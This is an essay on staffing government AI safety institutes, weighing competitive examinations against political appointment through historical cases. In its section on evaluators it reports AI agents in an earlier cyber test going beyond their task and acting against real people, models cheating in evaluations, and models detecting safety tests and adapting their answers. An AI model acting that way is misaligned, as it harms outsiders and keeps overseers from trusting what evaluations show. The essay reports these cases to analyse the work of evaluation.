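# Competitive examinations and political appointment as ways to staff government AI safety institutes

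## Two ways to fill a government post, and what AI evaluators do

Governments choose their staff mainly by competitive examination or by appointment. In an examination, candidates sit a common test and the highest scorers get the posts. In an appointment, a person with the authority to hire picks someone. Most states have used both, often in the same department. Historians and economists have studied several countries as they moved from one to the other.

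AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, now face this choice. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American institute is part of the standards agency NIST and was renamed CAISI in June 2025. Its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, shows that the name has changed again. Both institutes need evaluators, the technical employees who design, run or interpret tests of AI models. The job is only a few years old, and people who can do it could earn far more at the companies whose models they would be testing.

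### The hiring methods

A ranked examination is a test open to all eligible candidates, after which the government offers posts in order of score. Officials often set a fixed quota of posts or passes before the examination, so the score of the last person to get a place becomes the cut-off. If 2,000 people compete for 50 posts and nobody turns down an offer, the pass mark is the fiftieth-best score. A candidate with the same answers might get in one year and miss out the next, because the cut-off moves with the strength of the field. Many employers use tests only to shortlist applicants and then let a manager choose among them, which is not a ranked examination because the scores do not determine who gets the job.

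Political appointment covers posts that elected leaders or their delegates can fill at their discretion, and usually dismiss people from in the same way. The United States recently added a classification for political appointees, Schedule G, based on an executive order. *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026) reports on hiring under it. Patronage, or the spoils system, is the narrower practice of giving government posts to supporters, relatives or clients of those in power.

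Scholars define "patronage" differently. Oliveros and Schuster, in *Merit, Tenure, and Bureaucratic Behavior*, note that some writers use it only for the exchange of jobs for political services, some for any exchange of favours for support, and some for all discretionary appointments. Leucht, who matched old personnel records with voter registers, uses the last definition. The first is more useful for comparing hiring methods, because leaders also appoint people for reasons other than loyalty. A president can, for example, appoint an eminent scientist who never donated to the campaign. *Presidents and Patronage*, a study of 1,307 people whom the Obama administration appointed in its first six months, treats an appointee's ideology, competence and patronage value separately.

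Discretionary hiring, the broadest term, means that the person choosing may weigh candidates as they see fit, for good or bad reasons. It includes a laboratory head recruiting a gifted former student and a mayor recruiting a cousin.

### Four rules inside a "merit system"

People who argue about a "merit system" tend to treat four separate matters as one: how the government chooses officials, who may apply, whether politicians can dismiss officials for political reasons, and what officials earn. A government can change any one of these without changing the others.

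American policy in 2026 changed only how some officials can be dismissed. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) issued a rule that lets agencies move "policy-influencing" posts into a class named Schedule Policy/Career. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career*, these posts do not normally change hands when a new president arrives. They remain career jobs that agencies fill on a nonpartisan basis, but their holders lose the usual procedures and appeals against removal. Wagner (2026) reported in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* that agencies got one week in June to reclassify thousands of staff. Someone could therefore win such a post in open competition and then keep it only as long as a politician wishes.

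Eligibility and pay can also vary independently of the selection rule. AISI states on its careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, that it can hire almost all nationalities for technical roles, while non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. In a 2026 advert for a cyber security researcher, AISI promised recruitment "by merit on the basis of fair and open competition", the standard civil service formula. The most junior version of the post carried a base salary of £42,495 and a "technical talent allowance" of at least £42,505, which doubled the pay without changing the selection rule.

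The distinction matters for reading evidence because when a reform changes several rules at once, researchers cannot tell which change caused the results. Oliveros and Schuster tried to separate the effects of two such rules. They asked 558 career public servants in the Dominican Republic to choose between pairs of imaginary colleagues, randomly varying characteristics that included entry by examination and job security. Respondents associated entry by examination with less corruption, less campaigning for parties and, more weakly, greater motivation to work. They associated job security only with less campaigning. These findings are beliefs about imaginary people rather than observations of conduct, but the respondents worked in a highly politicised state and had reason to know how their colleagues behaved.

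### The case for examinations

Patronage depends on politicians having jobs to give out, and a ranked examination stops them from choosing who gets those jobs. A clerk hired for a high score owes no politician support at election time. Oliveros and Schuster recount that some scholars go further and argue that officials who rose by a different route from the politicians will have different interests, which gives each group a motive to check the other. An examination also leaves a public record. Anyone who can see the scores and appointments can tell whether the government followed its own rule, which is hard to do with an interview.

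The claim about ability is less certain. An open test reaches people no minister has met, and a larger pool should contain more talent. Whether the government picks the talented applicants depends on what the test measures. Countries that recruit by merit tend to have less corruption and better services, but Oliveros and Schuster warn that the causation may run both ways, because a corrupt government has good reason to avoid examinations.

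Competitive examinations can also harm the candidates who fail, and nearly everyone fails when a popular service has a fixed quota. Ijaz, in *Failing Merit-Based Civil Service Exams Can Reduce Institutional Trust and National Identification*, summarises work by the political scientist Nicholas Kuipers, who found that failing can leave candidates with less trust in institutions and a weaker attachment to the nation.

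### The case for appointment

Appointment is faster than examination, which needs a syllabus, a date, markers and an appeals process. A minister or director can telephone a suitable person the same day. Appointment can also draw on private knowledge. Someone who has worked with a candidate for two years knows whether that candidate finishes projects and admits mistakes, and very little of this would show in a written exam. In a field with few experienced people, many of whom know one another, such knowledge may be the best information available about a candidate.

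The democratic argument for political appointment is that voters elect leaders to change what the government does, and officials whom leaders cannot choose or remove may put off those changes until the next election. The political scientist Terry Moe used the phrase "responsive competence" to describe the ideal appointee, a capable person who also wants to deliver what the elected leader promised.

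In *How Patronage Delivers*, Toral (2023) found evidence that this sometimes happens among directors of municipal schools in Brazil. Politically appointed directors became less effective at raising pupils' learning once they lost their political connections, which suggests that the connections had been helping. Politicians were also less likely to replace appointed directors who had met a target for pupils' learning than those who had missed it. In surveys, appointees reported more frequent contact with politicians, and more trust in them, than other officials did. Toral warns that an official whom a politician can easily watch, reward and punish is as useful to a corrupt politician as to an honest one.

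Toral's result also depends on a published measure of the official's performance, which Brazilian schools had and many offices lack. An evaluator's output is much harder to score.

### What an evaluator does

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a test on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practising attacks). AISI's earlier ranges had contained a weak path for models to find. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that Zero Energy was meant to measure whether models could find and exploit a route into a company network when nobody had planted one.

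The staff first had to build the range, a simulated company network. Designing, building and securing it took five months, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). AISI worked with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a fictional firm doing sensitive research, with separate systems of Windows accounts for its corporate, management and research arms, and protections such as encrypted internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators. Each model began on an attacker's machine connected to the network, with no login. It had to recover the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the main administrator account in the research section. This is easy to mark because the model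 either produces the right string or does not.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

Evaluators had to do more work to turn those counts into a finding. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the figures do not describe the products that the public uses. No human defenders were on watch, and one important Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router in the range also let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and reach protected services without first breaking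 into the outward-facing machines. The models still had to do original security research to reach the administrator's account, but they started from a better position than the designers intended. An evaluator who only counted successes could have missed the router error.

Such work takes several skills that are rarely found in one person. The most visible is building the environment, which can go wrong in ways that hurt outsiders. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier cyber evaluation in which agents with internet access went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of them after tightening internet access, adding live monitoring and reconsidering the design of its evaluations.

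Evaluators need machine learning engineering because a model needs scaffolding, the software through which it uses tools and works over many steps. Employers differ on how much of this knowledge they require. An AISI advert for research engineers, which Jobijoba reposted, lists research engineering, Python and knowledge of model evaluations among the required experience. In 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a related post on AI and offensive security. It put engineering judgement and experimental rigour first and did not require deep machine learning expertise.

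Evaluators also need different knowledge for different risk areas. The American centre's remit includes cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and someone who can secure a Windows network can rarely judge whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work. A single exam for all evaluators would have to leave out most of this specialist knowledge or test everyone on subjects that most of them will never use.

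Experimental design includes deciding how many runs to make, how much computing to allow each one, and which older model to include for comparison. It also includes checking whether a success was real. NIST has published a research post on models that cheat in evaluations, where a good score may reflect a flaw in the marking rather than ability.

The most unusual skill is judging whether a model is behaving differently because it is being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests. A model that does so may give the answers its testers expect. Small inconsistencies in the simulated data or tools can reveal the test, so an evaluator has to imitate ordinary use convincingly and then decide how far to trust the good behaviour observed. Few older occupations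 offer practice in this. Bank inspectors and auditors also examine people who prepare for their visits, but they can reduce the problem by arriving unannounced.

### Why a bad hire is hard to notice

Suppose two evaluators test whether the same model can break into networks. One builds good scaffolding and finds that it can. The other builds poor scaffolding, watches the model fail, and reports that it is safe in this respect. There may be no visible error in the second report. According to Zorz, AISI pointed out that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guide could have improved its results. A model's failure therefore shows only that it did not succeed under the conditions of the test.

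The two kinds of error also differ in who will complain. If an evaluator raises a false alarm, the developer has good reason to contest it, and someone will recheck the work. If an evaluator misses a real danger, the developer is content and the model goes on sale. Harm may follow months later, through a user whom nobody connects with the model. It may also never come, and then a weak evaluator looks as good as a strong one. These errors matter, since AISI told applicants in one advert, Built In's *Cybersecurity Engineer*, that their evaluations would help determine how advanced systems are assessed before deployment. An institute could catch some of the misses by having a second team repeat a sample of its tests, but this would take up staff it is already short of.

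This is a problem for both methods of hiring. A Brazilian mayor could look up a school's results and replace its director, but a minister has no comparable figure for an evaluator, so political supervision is much weaker. Examiners also need a measure of good evaluation to learn whether high scorers make better evaluators. There are two separate questions to ask about each historical case: whether the score predicts how well people do the job, and whether the method keeps out improper influence from a party, a family or, at an AI safety institute, a company whose models are under test. The answers can differ, because a fair test may examine useless knowledge and a minister who hires only friends may still hire able people.

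## Examinations in imperial China and British India

Imperial China chose officials by examination for about 1,300 years, testing them on subjects that had little to do with their work. Britain began examining candidates for its government in India in the 1850s, and the test's designers deliberately left out Indian subjects. India allows a better comparison of hiring methods because exam recruits and patronage appointees ran districts at the same time for some years, and records of their work survive.

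### Quotas and classics in China

By the Qing dynasty (1644–1911), the Chinese examination had three levels. *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability* (Bai and Jia, 2015) describes an entry examination in each prefecture (the unit below a province), then a provincial one, then a national one that could lead to high office. Men who passed the first level did not get a post, but they were exempt from taxes and corporal punishment and could earn a living as teachers or as secretaries to officials. At least two million men registered for each round, competing for about 30,000 places.

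The government fixed the number of passes for each prefecture. Every county had its own quota, usually 8, 12, 15 or 20, and the counties in a prefecture competed for some extra places. Officials set these numbers roughly by administrative rank, then kept them fixed from 1724 to 1851 and again from 1873, regardless of population changes. The quotas gave every region some members of the elite, but an essay good enough to pass in one prefecture could fail in the next.

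Candidates in imperial China wrote about the Confucian classics. Clerks copied out each essay before marking so that examiners could not recognise the handwriting, and in 1781 the emperor had 56 officials in Gansu province executed for selling degrees. These measures protected the fairness of the contest, but the syllabus left out science and engineering. After China lost a series of wars to Western powers and Japan, many intellectuals blamed the examination for picking obedient men who could recite texts over men with technical knowledge or political ability.

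The government relaxed the essay format in 1901 and planned in January 1904 to phase out the examination over ten years. Japan then defeated Russia, a victory Chinese reformers credited to Japan's schools, and on 2 September 1905 the Empress Dowager Cixi abolished the examination at every level. Another reason, according to the edict, was that students would keep preparing for the examination and neglect modern subjects as long as it remained a route to high status.

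Bai and Jia used the quotas to measure the political effect of abolishing the examinations. Where a prefecture had many places for its population, more men had a real hope of rising, so more lost that hope when the examinations ended in 1905. They traced the home prefectures of 1,277 members of revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906. After abolition, a rise of one standard deviation in the logarithm of places per head was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point increase in the probability that a prefecture produced revolutionaries, about half the average rate. No such difference was emerging before 1905, and the quotas did not predict where the earlier Boxer Rebellion broke out. Prefectures with more places per head were also more likely to see early uprisings in 1911, the year of the revolution that ended the dynasty.

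An examination that people think is fair can keep ambitious men attached to a government, though Kuipers found that failing one can weaken that attachment. The quotas cannot show whether men who had mastered Confucius governed better than others would have.

### Nomination by the East India Company

The East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India. Its directors nominated its civil officials. *Civil Service Exams and Bureaucrat Performance* (Robertson, 2026) cites historical research finding that about 23 per cent of nominees were relatives of a director and another 55 per cent came from the directors' wider social circles. One director found company positions for nearly all of his nineteen children. Some nominations sold for as much as £3,500.

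From 1806 the nominees attended Haileybury, the company's college near London, where they studied law, political economy and Asian languages alongside classics and mathematics. Lowell and Stephens (1900) report in *Colonial Civil Service* that in 1839 thirty nominees passed the college's entrance test and about ten failed. The teaching was good (the economist Malthus was one of the first professors), but the directors also governed the college and protected their nominees from punishment. The officials whom exam recruits later replaced had therefore passed some tests, but only after a director had picked them.

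Parliament first tried to introduce competition in 1833, when it told the East India Company's directors to name four candidates for every vacancy and select among them by examination. Four years later it allowed the company to suspend the rule. An Act of 1853, thirty years before the American reform of 1883, ended the directors' right to nominate and opened the competition to any natural-born subject of the Queen.

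### Macaulay's case for general learning

Thomas Babington Macaulay, a historian and politician who had served in the government of India, was the reform's best-known advocate. In a June 1853 speech, printed in Hansard under the title *Government of India Bill*, he argued for ranking candidates rather than setting a pass mark. He said that an examiner deciding whether one young man was fit for India would be tempted to pass him when his weeping father and heartbroken mother pleaded for him. In a competition, the parents could hardly ask the examiner to say that their son had beaten someone who beat him. Macaulay concluded that competition would keep the standard high without any effort by the examiners.

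He also argued that success in academic contests predicted success in life. Among Cambridge mathematicians, he said, the top class had produced twenty distinguished men for every one from the third class, and he listed the judges who had taken high honours. This evidence is weaker than he thought, because a high place at Cambridge helped a man's career at the bar and in politics, and so may have caused some of the success it appeared to predict.

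Macaulay argued that the subject of an examination hardly mattered, as long as it was hard, because competing in it would reveal intelligence and industry. In an 1833 speech, reprinted in his *Miscellaneous Writings and Speeches*, he said that if English universities taught Cherokee instead of Greek, the best Cherokee scholar would still generally be a superior man, and he said the same of astrology. On this view, China could have selected able officials with the Confucian syllabus too, and an AI safety institute could examine applicants in mathematics or programming before anyone agrees on a syllabus for testing models.

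A committee under Macaulay turned the idea into an examination. Its report, dated November 1854, was printed in 1855. The committee held that a broad education was the best preparation for any demanding profession, and that officials in remote districts, far from libraries, could not make up for a poor one later. It also expected most candidates to fail, and did not want them to have spent their youth on languages that were useless outside India.

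The committee proposed a maximum of 6,875 marks:

| Subject | Marks |
|---|---|
| English composition, history and literature | 1,500 |
| Mathematics | 1,000 |
| Greek | 750 |
| Latin | 750 |
| Natural sciences | 500 |
| Moral sciences (philosophy and logic) | 500 |
| French, German, Italian, Sanskrit and Arabic | 375 each |

Candidates could choose their subjects and got no credit for superficial knowledge of one. The committee correctly expected that nobody would reach half marks. Between 1855 and 1879, the best successful candidate got 48 per cent and the average was 24 per cent.

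The committee admitted that writing Greek and Latin verse was of no direct use to a judge or a financier. It gave marks for verse because the ablest boys in England were all trying to excel at it, so the winner was probably very able. That reasoning holds only for people who have had the chance, and a reason, to study the subject. The committee recognized that Scots seldom learned to write Latin verse, and it spread the marks over many subjects so that they could still win places. Candidates educated in India would be at a much greater disadvantage than Scots.

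Training for the job came after selection. The committee wanted recruits to study Indian history, law, finance and at least one Indian language for one or two years, then take a second examination that would determine their seniority. The government was so short of officers that it largely skipped this stage for the first three intakes. From 1859 recruits studied these subjects for a year before sailing, and from the mid-1860s for two years.

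The committee had also been sure that good examiners could defeat cramming. Lowell and Stephens report that the share of successful candidates who used special tutors rose from about a third in 1865 to about 84 per cent in 1874. By 1874, the average time with a tutor had grown from six or seven months to fifteen or sixteen. British officials disagreed about whether tutoring harmed the candidates' education, but it made competing more expensive, including for those who failed.

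### Robertson's comparison of district officers

Each district in British India had an officer in charge of its police, taxes and general administration. Robertson collected records on the officers who served in Bengal, Bombay, Madras and the Northwest Provinces between 1846 and 1885. The main data set has 3,169 observations, each covering one district in one year. Exam recruits were in charge in 18 per cent of them.

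The basic equation is:

*outcome = β × (1 if the officer was an exam recruit, 0 if not) + district effect + year effect + error*

The district effect removes lasting differences between places, such as poor soil. The year effect removes anything that affected all districts at once, such as a change of policy in Calcutta. β is the average gap that remains between exam recruits and patronage appointees. Only years in which both kinds of officer held districts help estimate it.

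Robertson then let the gap vary with the officer's entrance score. The table shows the average gap in percentage points, then the gap for an officer near the bottom of the successful candidates (the 5th percentile) and for one near the top (the 95th). An asterisk marks a gap statistically distinguishable from zero at the 5 per cent level.

| Outcome | Patronage average | All exam recruits | Low scorer | High scorer |
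|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superiors commended the officer | 25% | +17.6* | +7.7 | +23.8* |
| Share of land tax collected | 94% | +0.6 | +2.2 | +0.5 |
| Famine in the district (*Imperial Gazetteer*) | 9% | −3.2 | −1.3 | −5.1 |
| Famine in the district (Srivastava's maps) | 16% | −5.6* | −0.9 | −10.3* |

Exam recruits were about 70 per cent more likely than patronage appointees to win a commendation. Robertson's abstract gives 80 per cent, which the table does not support. The true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 29 percentage points.

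Exam recruits collected no more land tax. In Madras they sold about twice as much of tax defaulters' property by estimated value, but this result is only marginally significant, and the sales did not clearly raise more money. Robertson interprets the sales as a sign of efficiency, though the defaulters may have seen them as harsher enforcement.

In both historical sources, famines were about a third less common under officials recruited by examination, but the difference is statistically clear only in Srivastava's maps, which cover fewer years.

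Robertson's central conclusion is that the top scorers account for nearly all of the improvement, while low scorers did about as well as patronage appointees. If so, Macaulay was largely right, because rank in a test of Greek, mathematics and English literature helped predict who could run an Indian district. Entrance scores also predicted results in the later examinations. Each extra percentage point at entry was associated with an extra 0.73 of a point later, and the association was at least as strong for languages as for law. This fits the Cherokee argument well, although predicting results from one set of written papers to another is easier than predicting job performance.

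### How well the result holds up

The contrast between high and low scorers is less certain than Robertson suggests. The two columns in the table are points on a straight line fitted to all the exam recruits, and for commendations the slope of that line is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The low scorers' 7.7-point advantage over patronage appointees is also imprecise. They may have been no better, or up to 20 points better. The slope is clearly different from zero only for famine as recorded in Srivastava's maps.

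A second difficulty is that the two groups joined at different times. In any given year the exam recruits were younger and less experienced, and Robertson does not list experience among the controls. If experience makes officers better, the study understates the benefit of the examination. It could instead overstate the benefit if some of the ablest patronage appointees had moved up to higher posts by the 1870s, leaving weaker colleagues in the districts. Robertson responds to concerns about postings by noting that promotion went strictly by seniority, and that districts under the two kinds of officer had similar railways, rainfall, droughts and tax bills. This makes it unlikely that exam recruits got the easy districts, but it does not show that the patronage appointees still running districts were typical of their generation.

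The two groups also trained differently, one at Haileybury and the other through the probation system. Robertson's estimates of the reform's effect include any effect of training, so they do not isolate the effect of selection.

The commendations are superiors' opinions and come only from Bengal and a few years in the Northwest Provinces. Since promotion followed seniority, many of those superiors had presumably entered by patronage, and any loyalty to fellow patronage appointees would have shrunk the gap. But they may also have been impressed by well-written reports, which would have favored exam recruits, since the entrance examination gave 500 marks for English composition. The tax figures, which depend less on opinion, show no gap. Robertson's case that exam recruits governed better therefore depends heavily on the famine results, which are firm in only one of the two sources.

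Robertson's estimate of the cost of nepotism also calls for caution. Patronage appointees who shared a surname with a director left about 40,000 rupees more tax uncollected each year than exam recruits who did. But these appointees collected about as much as other patronage appointees and won commendations slightly more often. The gap comes from a small number of exam recruits with directors' surnames who collected unusually well, so it is weak evidence about whether directors' relatives were worse than directors' friends.

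The evidence that the examination weakened the directors' influence is stronger. Nearly a quarter of the patronage appointees in the data shared a surname with a director, compared with about 5 per cent of the exam recruits. Families from counties where directors' surnames were common still won more than their share of places, but by a smaller margin than before.

Macaulay also wanted the service to stay closed, so that a governor-general could not give senior posts to his relatives and would have to fill them with men already in the service. He quoted Lord William Bentinck, who said that in seven years as governor-general he had managed to help only one old friend. An entrance examination does not guarantee protection from political interference after recruitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *Indian Administrative Service Meets Big Data* (2016) describes such interference as a serious problem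 in the colonial service's modern successor, which also examines its recruits.

### Indian candidates

Macaulay told Parliament in 1853 that under open competition Indians alone would determine when they entered the service. In practice, they had to travel to London, where the government held every examination until 1922, and compete in subjects that British schools taught. In 1863, Satyendranath Tagore became the first Indian to succeed. Of the 1,047 successful candidates between 1855 and 1879, only about ten had Indian surnames.

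According to Hansard, an MP told the Commons in 1868 that requiring candidates to sit an examination in London broke the Queen's promise to admit subjects of every race impartially. Hansard also records that in 1894 a defender of the system answered similar complaints by saying that Indians had the same right to compete as Englishmen or Canadians, but conceded that distance and religious objections to crossing the sea had kept many away.

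Robertson looked for bias by comparing recruits' entrance scores with their results in later examinations on law, languages and other subjects they would need in India. If Indians later outscored British recruits who had the same entrance score, the entrance examination had underrated them. Robertson reports an average Indian advantage of more than 22 percentage points. But that figure matches a regression coefficient that gives the advantage only for candidates with an entrance score of zero. At the average entrance score, the same regression implies an advantage of about 9 points, or roughly half a standard deviation.

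Most of the advantage came from languages. Indians predictably did well in Indian languages, but officers needed these every day, and the entrance examination gave no marks for any of the living ones. With only about ten Indian recruits, the size of the gap is very uncertain. Data on successful candidates also cannot show how many able Indians the examination turned away or how many never made the journey. A similar concern, that a general test may shut out capable people from some groups, motivated the legal challenge that led the American government to abandon a federal examination in 1981.

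### When a quota reaches low scorers

Macaulay's belief that competition keeps up the standard by itself assumes many more good candidates than posts. The Indian examination had too few good candidates in its early years. The government needed officers quickly, and in some years it took more than 40 or 50 per cent of everyone who sat. Robertson calculates that about a fifth of those hired between 1855 and 1879 ranked too low among their fellow candidates to have won a place in any year from 1864 onwards. In China, by contrast, about 1.5 per cent of candidates passed the entry level.

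Entrance scores predicted later examination results about as well among these weaker recruits as among the rest, so the test still ranked people sensibly. But the government set the number of posts by its need for staff and had to go a long way down the list to fill them. If Robertson's estimates for low scorers are right, the last people it hired may have been little better than the directors' nominees, despite having been through a long and expensive competition. A minimum score would have kept them out but left some posts in India empty.

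## The Pendleton Act in American customs houses and post offices

Parliament ended nomination for all new recruits to the Indian civil service at once, but the American Congress began with only some offices. The Pendleton Act of 1883 introduced examinations in large customs houses and post offices and let small ones keep hiring through party connections. Economists can therefore compare the two groups over the same years.

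### The spoils system at work

For most of the nineteenth century, American presidents traded federal jobs to members of Congress and local party leaders in exchange for support. *Replacing Political Patronage with Merit* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) reports that each employee owed the party an "assessment" of 2 to 10 per cent of salary. The party sent a request with a return envelope and checked who had paid. Employees who had not paid lost their jobs. In 1878 the Republican Congressional Committee raised $106,000, $80,000 of it from federal employees. The jobs seem to have paid more than similar private work, so taxpayers were indirectly funding the campaigns.

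Employees also organised meetings and escorted voters to the polls, and they expected to lose their posts when their patron lost an election. Under Grover Cleveland, the first Democrat to win the presidency in a generation, 43,087 village postmasters were removed, suspended or asked to resign.

The customs service brought in more than half of federal revenue, and some of its work took skill. The duty on many goods depended on their value, so customs officers had to know foreign prices well enough to catch importers who undervalued their goods (Moreira and Pérez 2021, *Civil Service Exams and Organizational Performance*). In 1877 a Treasury commission judged the workforce at the New York customs house at least a fifth too large. It reported that some clerks had no duties and that weighers copied the weight marked on a package instead of weighing it. President Hayes was fighting a New York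 senator for control of the customs house at the time, so his administration had a motive for finding fault.

Patronage had also become a burden on the politicians who ran it. The federal civilian workforce roughly doubled between 1871 and 1881, to about 100,000. James Garfield complained in 1870 that members of Congress spent a third of their working hours on job requests. In July 1881 a disappointed office-seeker shot Garfield, who was by then president. Garfield's death gave reformers a powerful example. Republicans who expected to lose the 1884 election also hoped that reform would protect their appointees.

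### What Congress changed in 1883

Congress asked for examinations "practical in their character" that would test fitness for the duties of the post, according to the National Archives' *Pendleton Act (1883)*. Macaulay had wanted the opposite for India. The customs service set nine different examinations, all covering spelling, copying, handwriting and arithmetic. Aspiring clerks also did bookkeeping, and aspiring gaugers carried out a measuring task. The gaugers' examination was an early work-sample test, in which candidates do part of the job under set conditions.

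An official with a vacancy could choose among the four highest scorers or, from 1888, the top three. Congress also limited favouritism by letting its members vouch only for an applicant's character and place of residence, and by barring a third member of any family that already had two in covered grades.

The Act also made it a crime for federal officials to ask employees for political contributions and forbade them to dismiss anyone for refusing to pay. These rules applied in every federal office, so they cannot explain later differences between offices with and without examinations.

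The Act gave employees no general protection from dismissal. *The Continuing Political Conflict over Control of Federal Employees* (Johnson and Libecap, 1994) quotes a Senate report of 1882, according to which the bill "does not touch the questions of tenure of office". The text protects only people who refuse to give money or political service, so a new chief could still dismiss a clerk for belonging to the wrong party. The introduction on the National Archives page is therefore too broad when it credits the Act with outlawing political dismissals of covered staff. President McKinley first required just cause for removal in 1897, and Congress strengthened that rule by law in 1912.

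At first the examinations applied to the 11 customs districts and 23 post offices with at least 50 employees. Together with the departments in Washington, these accounted for about a tenth of federal jobs. Labourers, Senate-confirmed officials and customs employees earning less than $900 a year were exempt.

### Better recruits in the customs houses

Moreira and Pérez compared the 11 covered customs districts with 36 smaller ones that had at least ten employees, using staff and financial records from the 1870s to 1893. Their basic equation is:

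*outcome = β × (1 for a covered district after 1883, 0 otherwise) + district effect + year effect + error*

β is the change in the covered districts after 1883 minus the change in the uncovered ones. It measures the effect of the examinations only if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. The two groups had moved in parallel before 1883, and no district seems to have cut staff to stay below 50 employees. Moreira and Pérez found no effects when they reran the analysis with invented thresholds.

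Staff lists matched to earlier censuses show what many recruits had done before they were hired. After the reform, new hires in posts that required an examination were 9 percentage points more likely to have had a professional occupation, such as law or accountancy, and 11 points less likely to have been unskilled or without an occupation. Before the reform, fewer than one recruit in ten had come from professional work. Recruits to exempt posts showed no clear change.

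A previous occupation is only an indirect sign of ability, and written tests may favour professional people whether or not they make better customs officers. The examinations were practical and required only an ordinary school education, but Moreira and Pérez found in a companion study that testing reduced the hiring of people from poorer backgrounds, especially among applicants from states where access to schooling was more unequal.

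Staff also stayed longer after the reform. On average, about 47 per cent of employees disappeared from the staff list within two years. The reform lowered this rate in covered districts by 12.6 percentage points, or 27 per cent of the average. The fall was about 24 points in the two periods when the presidency changed parties, and small and statistically unclear in the others.

By 1893, nearly 60 per cent of employees in the covered districts had entered by examination. Moreira and Pérez found no detectable improvement in the revenue these districts collected for each dollar they spent, even when they extended the data to 1903. That ratio should have risen if better recruits and longer service had improved the work.

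Revenue per dollar is an incomplete measure because it leaves out how quickly officers cleared goods and how accurately they applied the tariff. An honest officer who stopped overcharging importers would have lowered revenue. But reformers had campaigned on the high cost of collecting customs duties, so revenue per dollar was a fair test of one of their main promises.

### Jobs that needed no examination

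The $900 rule let customs chiefs easily avoid the examination by creating more posts below that salary and filling them as before. Moreira and Pérez found that the reform raised the share of employees in exempt posts by about 19 percentage points, and by 26 points among new hires. They report that low-paid posts nearly doubled. Posts reserved for political appointees and their assistants, which the rules limited in number, did not grow as a share of the total.

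The customs house in Burlington, Vermont, had 21 posts subject to examination when Cleveland's appointee took over, but only three by March 1888. The Civil Service Commission, which ran the examinations, complained that chiefs could remove a job from its control by cutting the salary or changing the title.

Across the covered districts, employment in exempt posts rose by about 62 per cent. Employment in technical posts such as clerk and inspector fell by about 20 per cent, though that estimate is less certain. The reform left the customs budget unchanged, so a district that employed fewer clerks could spend the money on several cheaper patronage workers. Before the reform, people in these low-paid jobs were less likely than other customs staff to have a professional background or be able to read.

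Some chiefs may have wanted discretion for good reasons, such as hiring a capable person who tested badly. Moreira and Pérez doubt that this was the main motive, because turnover had closely followed changes of party. The examination improved recruitment to the posts it covered, but it also encouraged chiefs to hire into posts it didn't cover. Managers at an agency that examines its permanent staff but can hire contractors or temporary advisers freely would face the same temptation to avoid the examination.

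### The collectors

A politically appointed collector ran each customs district and hired and could dismiss its staff. Presidents continued to nominate collectors until the government abolished the post in 1965. Collectors' performance seems to have had little to do with how long they stayed in office. Those who had brought in less revenue were no more likely to leave the following year. By contrast, the Brazilian politicians in Toral's study tended to keep school directors who met their targets.

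If collectors affected results, leaving their selection unchanged may have limited what examinations could achieve. Moreira and Pérez first found that a district's finances differed systematically from one collector to the next. But politicians might have replaced collectors when a district was already in trouble, so the researchers also studied 33 collectors who died in office between 1874 and 1903, comparing the three years before each death with the three years after. The timing of a death is unlikely to depend on revenue.

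Spending changed significantly more around these deaths than it normally would. The evidence for revenue per dollar was weaker, because differences this large would arise by chance about 8 or 9 times in 100 if collectors made no difference. In the published version of the study, Moreira and Pérez (2024) call the evidence that collectors affected performance "suggestive". The person in charge probably mattered, but this evidence cannot show that a collector chosen by examination would have done better.

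### Fewer errors in the post offices

The post office was a much larger organisation, and its mistakes were easier to count. In *Strengthening State Capacity*, Aneja and Xu (2023) collected records of misdirected mail for 2,319 cities. Clerks on the mail trains, who belonged to a separate branch of the service, recorded these errors, so local post offices did not have to report their own mistakes.

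The examinations reached 23 cities in 1883 and about 30 more as their post offices grew past 50 employees. In 1893 President Benjamin Harrison extended them to another 556 cities, which brought in every office with free home delivery. Aneja and Xu compared each group with cities that did not yet have the examinations, then combined the results. Delivery errors fell by 15 to 20 per cent. In the first 23 cities, where they had better data on workload, each carrier handled 8 to 10 per cent more mail and the cost per item fell by 10 to 12 per cent.

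Covered cities were far larger than other cities, and large cities may have been improving for other reasons. The estimates changed little when Aneja and Xu allowed cities of different sizes to follow different trends. The gains also remained when they excluded every city with a customs house.

The reform did not noticeably increase the number of staff. Recruits were much like earlier ones in birthplace, age, literacy, sex and race. This is limited evidence about ability, because about nine in ten recruits could already read, and Aneja and Xu did not compare previous occupations, which had changed in the customs houses. The examinations may have picked clerks who were better in ways that these records do not capture.

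The change in how long people stayed is much clearer. About 18 per cent of postal workers left in an average year, and the reform reduced this by 4 to 5 percentage points. Nearly all the reduction came in presidential election years. Average experience, which had been little more than a year, rose by at least seven months.

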